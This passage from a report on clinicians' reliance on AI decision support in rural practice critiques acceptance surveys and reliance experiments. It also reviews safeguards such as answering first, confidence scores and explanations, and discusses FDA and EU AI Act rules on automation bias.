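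A clinician can sincerely plan to use a panel and then not use it because the waiting room is full, the connection drops or most patients that week have sore throats. Suppose 80% of clinicians intend to use the panel next month, and 60% of them do, as do 20% of the rest. Then 52% of all clinicians use it (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2). Intention and use correlate at about 0.32, which a researcher could report as support for the model. But a health service that bought a licence for everyone who intended to use the panel would have bought 80 licences for every 52 clinicians who used it.

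The answer also depends on what each clinician means by "use". One may agree that she uses the panel regularly because she opens it twice a day, and another because she opens it every Friday. A third may have it open all day without reading it. Computer logs avoid these differences in interpretation, but a log of minutes would make the third clinician the heaviest user, and in a small clinic two people may share one login. A log of which advice appeared, for which patient and when, would be more informative than one of minutes.

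### Common method variance

When clinicians rate both a supposed cause and its effect on the same form, the two scores can rise and fall together because of how people answer. Some respondents agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some try to keep their answers consistent. This is called common method variance, which is variation that scores share because researchers measured them the same way.

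A small calculation shows how much this can matter. A loading is the correlation between a score and something that influences it. Suppose usefulness and use each have a loading of 0.8 on what they are supposed to measure and 0.45 on a shared answering habit. If the habit is unrelated to either one, then:

observed correlation = 0.8 × 0.8 × true correlation + 0.45 × 0.45

With a true correlation of 0.30, the observed correlation is 0.64 × 0.30 + 0.45² = 0.39.

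| True correlation | Loading on the habit | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Imperfect measurement alone would lower the correlation from 0.30 to 0.19, and the habit then raises it to 0.39. In the last row, two unrelated things appear related. The 0.45 is invented but not extreme. It means that the habit accounts for about 20% of the variation in each score, and *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010), a review of organisational research, put the average share at 18%, lower than earlier estimates.

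The usual correction for measurement error, which Dingel and colleagues applied to their pooled correlations, makes this problem worse. It divides the correlation by the consistent part of the scores, which includes the answering habit. In the example, the consistent part is 0.8² + 0.45² = 0.8425, so the corrected correlation is 0.3945 ÷ 0.8425 = 0.47, even further from the true 0.30.

Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the effect of common method variance*, tested how much this variance affects TAM. They collected 75 data sets on the correlation between perceived usefulness and use, from general information systems research rather than health care. All the studies measured usefulness with rating scales, but their measures of use differed.

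| How researchers measured use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer records | Time on the system | 0.16 | 3% |
| A number from the user | Hours of use last week | 0.29 | 8% |
| A frequency scale | "Not at all" to "very often" | 0.42 | 18% |
| An agreement scale | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 | 35% |

The health service's form belongs in the bottom row, so its correlation of 0.6 is about what one would expect from that kind of question. How use was measured explained 56% of the variation between studies. Straub and colleagues in 1995 and Szajna in 1996 had already questioned TAM because self-reports and computer records gave different results, but Sharma and colleagues point out that each had relied on a single study.

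Sharma and colleagues compared different studies, so studies that used different methods may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of software. Computer records may also give low correlations because time on a system is a poor measure of useful work. At most a dozen of the 75 data sets used such records, although the pattern remained when Sharma and colleagues left them out. They also mention a 2006 analysis by Malhotra and colleagues, which concluded that the bias in this field was not substantial. It is therefore fairly clear that rating both things on the same form inflates the correlation, but researchers disagree about by how much.

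Choudhury checked for common method bias in the Wisconsin study with Harman's test, in which a single factor accounting for more than half of the variation in all the answers is a warning sign. The result was 51.28%, and Choudhury lists common method bias among the study's limitations. The test is crude, and Sharma and colleagues note that its validity has yet to be established, so even a figure just below 50% would have been little reassurance.

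### When similar wording produces the result

Some correlations may come from similar wording in the survey items. For example, one of Davis's items for usefulness is about whether a system makes it easier to do one's job, which is worded much like the items for ease of use.

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of the technology acceptance model (TAM) they could reproduce without surveying anyone. They used latent semantic analysis, which measures how close two phrases are by whether their words tend to appear in the same articles or alongside the same other words. They applied it to about 85,000 articles from the business press and 163,000 from general newspapers, then treated the closeness of the questionnaire items as if it were survey data.

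After Gefen and Larsen dropped four of the 15 items, the rest fell into three groups, usefulness, ease and intention, as TAM predicts. In both collections, usefulness and ease accounted for 53% of the variation in intention. That is as much as in many surveys of real people, although none of the journalists had rated any software.

The result was much weaker with a second questionnaire, the one from Gefen's earlier study of online shoppers.

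| | Business press | General newspapers | Real shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in intention explained | 2% | 0% | 67% |
| Variation in usefulness explained | 34% | 30% | 48% |
| Path from ease to usefulness | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Word patterns reproduced the link between ease and usefulness almost exactly but could not explain why shoppers intended to buy. That first link is therefore the part of TAM most open to doubt on these grounds. The link between usefulness and intention depended on how researchers had worded the items. In *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses* (2025), synthetic answers generated from the meaning of technology acceptance items fell into the same groups as people's answers.

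Ease and usefulness may still be related. Journalists may write about them together because easy tools are often more useful, in which case the newspapers and the surveys reflect the same relationship. But if a researcher could have predicted a correlation from the wording of the questions, finding it among rural clinicians adds little to what was known about them.

### Stated views and prescribing

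Comparing what clinicians say with what they do avoids the problem of the shared form. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 86 intensive care doctors, a group very different from rural generalists. Each doctor worked through 16 computer-based cases, the first four for practice. The cases came from the records of patients with sepsis at Boston teaching hospitals. For each case, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour.

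Doctors prescribed for some patients with no advice. For others, they saw the doses that earlier doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses plus an explanation listing the five patient features that had contributed most to the recommendation. Seeing the AI's doses changed the fluid dose they prescribed by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice. With the explanation added, the change was 85 ml per hour, so the explanations had no clear extra effect.

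Before the experiment, doctors answered four questions about their attitude to AI. Those with more favourable attitudes prescribed doses very slightly closer to the AI's. The correlation between favourable attitude and distance from the AI's dose was −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for the vasopressor. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in distance. Afterwards, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors had followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

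That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment tested it less directly than it seems. Explanations barely changed the doses on average, so there was little effect for the ratings to predict. The doctors also did not state a dose before seeing the advice, so the study cannot distinguish relying on the advice from already agreeing with it. It also cannot measure calibrated reliance, since nobody knows the best dose for these patients. Still, the result is consistent with a finding from Tanzania, where drug dispensers rated a supposed AI highly but usually kept their own answers.

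Later intensive care studies closed two of these gaps. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI and then assessed six simulated patients in a mock ward, with an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed before seeing the AI's advice, which was either safe or unsafe. Doctors who had tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

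*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) also recorded prescriptions before and after the AI's advice. Physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information, so the closeness of a prescription to the AI's dose is a poor measure of the AI's influence. Physicians whose first prescription was far from the average dose were not detectably more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

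### What surveys do well

Surveys are cheap and quick, and they reach places that researchers seldom visit. A health service can send a form to 40 scattered clinics in an afternoon, while a researcher visiting one clinic each working day would need eight weeks and would see each clinic on only one day. Surveys are also the most direct way to learn what clinicians believe. A log can record that a nurse practitioner closed the AI advice panel, but not that she was worried about being sued.

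Surveys are most useful for finding obstacles before anyone spends money. Suppose a health service surveys its 40 clinics, 25 reply, and 15 of those report that their internet connection fails every week. The service knows that at least 15 clinics would have trouble with software that runs on a distant server, whatever the clinics that didn't reply would have said. A low response rate weakens this kind of finding much less than it weakens an average approval score.

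Better questions would also reduce the bias. Sharma and colleagues recommend asking for numbers instead of agreement, because this weakens the effect of answering habits and is easier than obtaining computer records. Asking "For how many of your last ten patients did you open the panel?" is better than asking whether a clinician uses the panel regularly, because clinicians may misremember the number but will at least all be answering the same question.

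Even an improved survey could not measure calibrated reliance. A clinician who follows wrong advice usually does not know that it is wrong, so she cannot report how often this happens.

### Limits of reliance experiments

Experiments record decisions but also simplify them. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper with no new data, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge clinical AI too narrowly, by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They include their own earlier research in this criticism.

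One objection is that experiments often force participants to either accept or reject advice, whereas clinicians in the Kenyan trial followed more than half of the red alerts only in part.

The timing of advice in experiments may also be unrealistic. In many experiments, clinicians give their own answer before they see the AI's. In a clinic, an alert may arrive too late to help much, after the clinician has entered an order, or a panel may show a diagnosis before she has thought of one. People tend to defer more when they see advice first, so experiments that ask clinicians to answer first may underestimate overreliance on such a panel.

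Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a diagnosis is only one part of caring for a patient. An incorrect AI diagnosis could lead a clinician to order a test or arrange an early follow-up that might help the patient, but an experiment that ends with the diagnosis would record only the mistake. This objection is weaker in a rural clinic without a laboratory, where a wrong diagnosis is less likely to lead to a test that corrects it.

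Finally, a tool may help in ways that no reliance score would measure. A nurse practitioner might reach her own diagnosis and then use the panel's explanation to persuade a distant hospital to admit the patient. She would have good reason to call the panel useful even though she had not relied on its advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in experiments that resemble clinical work more closely. They also warn that results for an AI in one role may not apply to another. These are good reasons not to judge a tool's whole value by an experiment, but weaker reasons to ignore evidence of overreliance, because the tool's usefulness for referrals does not help a patient who gets the wrong drug.

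### Measuring attitude and calibration together

The intensive care simulations come close to the study needed in rural practice, but they used specialists and imaginary patients. In a rural version, clinicians would complete a short questionnaire on usefulness, ease of use, trust and intention some weeks before the observations began. A code would link each clinician's answers to her decisions.

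For the next few weeks, she would enter her working diagnosis and plan before the panel displayed its advice. The software would log the advice and her final decision. Reviewers who did not know which answer came from whom would then judge the working diagnosis, the advice and the final decision. They should have more evidence than the written notes, since physicians who rated the Kenyan rollout's records often disagreed. For a patient with fever, for example, the clinic could send a blood sample to the city laboratory and give the reviewers the result.

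Suppose 40 clinicians each contribute 25 consultations, the panel is right 85% of the time, and clinicians working alone are right 77% of the time.

| First diagnosis | Panel's advice | Consultations | Used to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | 90 | RSR |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Neither |

If clinicians kept about 65% of their right answers when the panel was wrong, 90 cases would be enough to estimate the RSR to within about 10 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Reviewers could save time by focusing on the roughly 300 consultations in which the first diagnosis and the advice differed. They should also check a sample of the rest, since a mistake that the clinician and the panel share can still harm the patient.

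Writing down a first diagnosis may itself make clinicians more careful. Researchers could test this by having the software request a first diagnosis in a random half of a larger set of consultations, then comparing how often the final decision matched the advice in each half. The patients would be real, so researchers would not plant errors and would have to wait for the panel to give wrong advice.

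A study of this size could measure calibrated reliance for the group, but it could detect a link between reliance and attitudes only if the link was strong. Each clinician would supply about two cases in which she was right and the panel was wrong, too few for a meaningful individual score. Researchers could instead compare the half of the clinicians who rated the panel more useful with the half who rated it less useful. With 45 such cases in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a gap in RSR only if it was at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 8,000 consultations. The Kenyan clinics recorded nearly 40,000 visits in 11 weeks, so a large network could collect 8,000 quickly, but small rural clinics would have to pool their records.

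## Safeguards against overreliance in rural practice

A safeguard against overreliance should lower *w*, the chance that a clinician accepts wrong advice, without lowering *c*, the chance that she accepts right advice. If both fall, she has become more distrustful but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Researchers have tested most safeguards on lay people recruited online, and a few on clinicians working through written cases or images. None of the tests described here took place in a rural clinic.

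### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a nurse practitioner writes down "influenza" before the AI panel shows leptospirosis, she can compare her own diagnosis with the one on the panel. Asking for that first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples from medicine.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 Americans from an online job site. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

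| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing design. The designs therefore also made people less likely to benefit from good advice. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

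Forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, at least on the full task of choosing both ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues did not study fatigue, but a doctor near the end of a long queue may not want to think hard, even if she usually enjoys it.

Committing to an answer first can also make a clinician harder to correct. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini warn in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians may underuse an AI second opinion because they anchor on their own first diagnosis. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists answered before seeing the AI's advice, then corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The study does not show how much answering first contributed to this low correction rate.

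### Checks that stay silent

An AI check that runs in the background reads the patient's record and interrupts the clinician only when something looks wrong. By then she has already made a plan, so she decides first without an extra step, and she is not interrupted for most patients. AI Consult has worked this way since Penda rebuilt it.

In the Kenyan rollout, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. But the later trial's compliance figures combine good and bad alerts, so they do not show how often clinicians followed the few bad ones.

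One risk is that a clinician may take the absence of a warning as approval. In the rollout, physicians found an error in 21% of the diagnoses that ended with a green signal. Green should therefore mean only that the software found no problem. If a nurse practitioner stops asking about floodwater because the screen is green, the check becomes less safe than it looks.

Software can also withhold advice when its confidence score is low. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment with hospital clinicians and concluded that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall. This safeguard depends on the score being low in the cases where the advice is likely to be wrong. A model trained on city patients may give a high score to wrong advice about a farmer whose illness was rare in its training data, and the clinician would still see that advice.

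### Accuracy figures and similar cases

Telling a clinician that a panel is right 80% of the time doesn't tell her which 20% of its answers are wrong. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend showing physicians how the system performed on similar earlier cases. Their evidence is a study of 272 people in which information about similar cases improved decisions but a statement of overall accuracy did not.

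The 272 participants in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) were US adults, not physicians, recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. They judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and hours of work. The researchers chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expert knowledge.

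The AI's predictions were right for 32 of the 40 people. One group saw only its prediction, and another also learned that it was right 80% of the time. A third saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw its accuracy for similar people. Behzad and colleagues calculated that last figure by training a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes and using it to group similar people together.

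For four of the eight wrong predictions, the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80%, which gave a useful warning. For the other four, the researchers picked cases where the figures were misleadingly high. The table compares each group with the one that saw only the prediction. An odds ratio above 1 means people in that group were more likely to follow the advice.

| Information added | Average score | Right advice | Wrong advice, low figure | Wrong advice, high figure |
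|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People without any AI scored 78.0%, and only the groups shown the similar-case figure or confidence scores did clearly better. Gurney and colleagues are therefore right that the similar-case figure helped and the overall figure did not. But confidence scores helped at least as much, despite the title of their paper.

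Gurney and colleagues also write that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, the figure nearly doubled the odds that people would follow the wrong advice in those cases. It misled them somewhat less than a confidence score did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Both figures helped participants tell right advice from wrong when the figures were informative. By design, half of the AI's errors came with a misleading figure, so the study can't show how often this would happen in a clinic. Participants also learned after every judgement whether they had been right, feedback that nurse practitioners rarely get.

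A similar-case figure needs enough similar cases with known outcomes. If the panel finds ten earlier patients like the farmer and was right about eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. The match may also be poor. Ten city patients with the same age, fever and headache are not very similar to him if none of them worked in floodwater.

### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

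The effect of confidence scores was less clear among clinicians. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images online with advice from an AI that was about 81% accurate. About 60% of the clinicians were radiologists, and the others were oncologists or worked elsewhere in breast cancer care.

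The clinicians diagnosed one set of images without AI advice and then four sets of ten with increasingly detailed advice. For the first of these four sets, the AI gave only its diagnosis, and for the second it added a probability for each possible diagnosis. For the third, it also marked the suspected tumour on the image, and for the fourth it showed which parts of the marked area were more and less certain.

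When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted its advice less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. This is desirable if the AI's advice was less reliable in those cases. When the probability was 90% or more, clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than when they saw none, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to overreliance.

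That explanation is possible but poorly supported. The study did not report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Its summary describes a substantial rise in trust with high scores, but the measured rise was small and not statistically significant. The tool was 81% accurate, and clinicians who had its advice without scores were right about 74% of the time, so following it more often should have raised their accuracy. All participants also saw the stages in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scores from that of practice or fatigue.

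The clinicians' stress also rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the software added detail by marking the tumour, although they did not find the task noticeably more demanding.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a clinician check the reasoning behind a recommendation. If the panel lists "fever, city resident" as its reasons for ranking influenza first, the nurse practitioner can see that the panel has the wrong address for the farmer. This works only if she reads the explanation critically and if a wrong recommendation comes with a visibly bad reason.

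Experiments with clinicians provide little evidence that explanations protect against wrong AI advice. Healthcare Dive reports that in a hospital study published in JAMA, a standard AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

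A newer study of skin diagnosis tested nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians. According to Digital Health Insights, a language model's explanation raised the lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone.

Primary care clinicians did better. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead them and that they performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Columbia DBMI more cautiously writes that the effect weakened sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. This is encouraging for rural generalists, although the task covered only skin disease. It would be less so for the drug dispensers in Tanzania, whose training is much shorter.

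Explanations can help people make more right decisions overall while catching fewer of an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles agreed with 84.2% of right AI answers and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones when they saw a language model's explanation. When they saw a probability instead, they agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. At those rates, explanations would produce more right decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 72% of the time, though the study found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two displays. A clinic might still prefer probabilities if following wrong advice is more dangerous than rejecting right advice.

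### Training

Training can warn clinicians that software makes mistakes, show them where it tends to fail, or let them practise judging its advice. A warning is the easiest of these to provide and probably the least protective, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after a 20-hour course. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

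Practice with feedback is more promising. Everyone in the income study first judged ten practice cases, and participants who did better on these were later more likely to follow right advice. They were also less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI's figures gave reason to doubt it. Practice may not have caused this, because some participants may already have been better at guessing incomes. Still, skill at the task predicted calibrated reliance better than attitudes to AI usually have.

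The practice cases for a rural clinic should include some in which the advice was wrong, preferably for local patients. Penda's sessions discussed cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. That makes sense when clinicians ignore good alerts, but a course with only successes would teach them to follow the software whether or not it was right.

### The conflict between acceptance and protection

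TAM and UTAUT predict how willing clinicians will be to use a tool with each safeguard, but these predictions do not match the evidence on how well each safeguard protects against overreliance.

| Safeguard | What the models predict about uptake | Protection in tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Lower, because it takes more effort | Less overreliance among lay people, with some loss of right advice |
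| Silent checks | Higher, if false alarms are rare | Fewer errors in urban Kenya, but response to bad alerts unknown |
| Similar-case figures | Slightly higher, because they add information for little effort | Helpful among lay people when the figure is informative |
| Explanations | Higher, if clinicians find them useful | Little or none among clinicians |
| Training | Higher, because it makes a tool easier and adds support | Unknown |
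| Legal duties | Less dependent on intention, because they are compulsory | Unknown |

Explanations are the clearest case of a mismatch between how useful clinicians find a feature and how it affects their reliance on AI. The intensive care clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study found the AI more useful with explanations but agreed with it about as often as without them. A hospital that compared the AI with and without explanations by perceived usefulness would choose the version with them and might believe it had bought a safer tool. However, the doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment rated the usefulness of explanations at only about 2 out of 5.

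Buçinca and colleagues found the same conflict in forcing designs. Participants rated the statement "I would like to use this system frequently", which closely resembles a survey item for intention to use. Those who rated this statement and their trust higher did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants with more trust were also more likely to follow wrong suggestions about the ingredient, but not right ones.

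According to the paper's summary, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On five-point scales, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 for preference and 3.72 for trust, compared with 3.78 and 3.91 when advice appeared immediately. These differences were small and not statistically significant. The only clear difference was in perceived complexity, where the forcing designs were rated more complex (2.95 against 2.64). But even a small gap matters if a manager buys whichever version scores highest.

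In the invented survey at the start of this report, a one standard deviation increase in ease of use was associated with a 0.4 standard deviation increase in intention to use the panel. A safeguard that made the panel half a standard deviation harder to use would therefore lower intention by 0.2 standard deviations. Clinicians might offset this drop by rating the safer panel as more useful, but only if they noticed the errors it prevented. Those errors are hard to notice, since a patient who got the right antibiotic because the nurse practitioner paused looks the same as one who would have got it anyway.

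Clinicians have good reason to dislike extra effort. The 30-second wait would add 37.5 minutes to the day of a doctor who saw 75 patients, as some did in Pinggu. It would lengthen a two-to-four-minute visit by 12.5% to 25%. A doctor who could not spare that time would probably stop opening the panel, which would end both her overreliance and any benefit from the advice.

### Safeguards that cost less effort

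The conflict is less severe if the clinician pauses only for decisions where a mistake would be dangerous. About 80% of patients in Pinggu came for repeat prescriptions or referrals. Pausing for 30 seconds with each of the other 15 patients would take 7.5 minutes a day, while pausing only for five high-risk decisions would take 2.5 minutes.

The rule for choosing which decisions require a pause should not depend entirely on the AI's own estimate of risk. If the AI mistakes a farmer's leptospirosis for influenza, it may also rate the case as low-risk and skip the pause. A simple rule based on facts in the record, such as more than three days of fever or a dangerous drug combination, does not depend on the AI's diagnosis. It would still miss dangerous cases that nobody thought to include.

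Software could also wait for the clinician's diagnosis before showing its own. This would add almost no work if clinicians behave like the doctors in Pinggu, who had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished entering the symptoms. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference in overreliance between answering first, asking for advice and waiting, although the experiment may have been too small to detect one. If all three protect equally well, a clinic has little reason to choose the 30-second wait.

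Giving advice only when clinicians ask for it takes even less time, but it cannot help a clinician who is confidently wrong and never asks, as the first version of AI Consult showed.

Designs that protect against overreliance can be easy to understand. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, people solving visual puzzles rated probabilities slightly higher than a language model's explanations for understanding (4.21 against 4.10), and they recovered from more errors with the probabilities. On law school admission test questions, however, participants rated the explanations much higher (4.40 against 3.26).

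A health service could test safeguard designs in two steps. First, local clinicians would work through cases with known answers, including some with wrong AI advice, and the service would drop any design that didn't help them catch errors. It would then choose the remaining design with the highest acceptance score, because clinicians may switch off a safeguard they dislike.

### Distrust as a safeguard

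A clinician who rejects most advice will also reject most wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and she accepts 30% of its advice, whether or not it is right. She follows wrong advice in only 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3), but she rejects correct advice in 56% (0.8 × 0.7).

These figures are not enough to tell whether her distrust harms patients, because rejecting right advice does no harm if she reaches the same answer herself. If she is right half of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right, she rejects right advice and gets the answer wrong in 28% of all cases, and she avoids the AI's mistake and gets the answer right in 7%. If she is right 90% of the time, the figures are 5.6% and 12.6%, so her distrust does more good than harm.

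With *t* as the share of advice she accepts and *a* as her accuracy by herself:

final accuracy = 0.8*t* + *a*(1 − *t*)

| Accuracy by herself | Accepts no advice | Accepts 30% | Accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 81% |

General distrust protects patients only if the clinician is more accurate than the tool. The same nurse practitioner may be in the bottom row for sore throats and the top row for rare infections. She would do best to distrust the panel only on the illnesses she knows well, unless it is even less accurate than she is on the rare ones. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although one missed case of sepsis may matter more than several unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

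Distrust is a crude safeguard, but it takes no time. Until better information is available, a busy clinician may reasonably distrust a tool that nobody has tested on rural patients.

### Campaigns to raise trust

The table also shows that if a campaign to raise trust moves a clinician from accepting 30% of advice to accepting 90%, still without regard to its quality, she follows wrong advice in 18% of cases instead of 6%. Her accuracy rises from 59% to 77% if she is right half of the time on her own, but falls from 87% to 81% if she is right 90% of the time. A health service that ran the campaign for all its clinicians would make some more accurate and others less accurate, although all of them would accept more advice.

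The income study included a small version of such a campaign. Participants who learned that the AI was 80% accurate were more likely to follow its advice. The increase was similar for right and wrong advice, although the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. These participants' average score barely changed.

Richer displays can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants saw either a plain recommendation or one with separate advice from each source of data, explanations, or both. Between the plainest and richest versions, participants' rejection of wrong advice fell by 0.88 percentage points for every point their acceptance of right advice rose. The fall would have been exactly one point if they had become equally more likely to agree with all advice, right or wrong.

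Raising trust is sometimes appropriate. Penda's clinicians were ignoring alerts that were mostly sound, so encouraging them to respond was sensible. But Penda's managers had first reviewed the alerts, and a small rural clinic may have nobody who can do this. A campaign to raise trust there should begin with evidence that the tool works on local patients, and should track how often clinicians follow bad advice as well as how often they follow advice overall.

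### The US rules

United States law addresses overreliance mainly through the rules on which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 6 January version had replaced the 2022 guidance.

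Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text, under which software is exempt if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

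FDA notes that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion for exemption and remains a device. An alert that calls for immediate treatment of sepsis would probably remain a device. Software that lists possible causes of a farmer's fever could be exempt, in which case FDA would not review it as a device before a clinic used it.

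This approach assumes that a clinician has time to check a recommendation whenever the patient's condition is not urgent. In Pinggu, the time pressure came from the queue of patients. A repeat prescription is rarely an emergency, but a doctor with two minutes per patient cannot study the evidence behind an AI's advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

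The approach also depends on the clinician's expertise. One of FDA's examples of exempt software recommends treatments for kidney failure, and the clinician using it should have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice. A nurse practitioner working alone may lack the time or training that a kidney specialist usually has, and she is most likely to want advice about the diseases she knows least.

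FDA advises developers to describe the data behind a tool and the results of its clinical studies, so that professionals can judge whether it suits their patients. This could help rural clinicians directly, for example by showing them that a tool's data came only from city patients. But the guidance is not legally binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

### The EU rules

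Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Those overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

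These duties do not yet apply. High-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to delay them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Medical devices belong to the second group, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) explains.

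The full duties may not apply to clinical software even after the later date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules. Under the proposal, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act would apply to AI-enabled medical devices only to a limited extent.

Article 14 relies heavily on awareness of automation bias, which was not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Context includes crowded waiting rooms and the lack of a laboratory, which a software company cannot fix by itself.

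The article also assumes that the overseer has the time and expertise to override the system. In a clinic with one nurse practitioner, she is both the user and the overseer. The Act requires two competent people to verify certain results separately, but only for remote biometric identification. A similar rule for medicine would be hard to follow where the nearest colleague is hours away.

Regulators could ask for more than an on-screen warning. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risks and context of use, and it allows providers to specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out. For a tool sold to rural clinics, a regulator could take this as grounds to ask whether a single clinician can check the advice during an ordinary visit with the tests she has.
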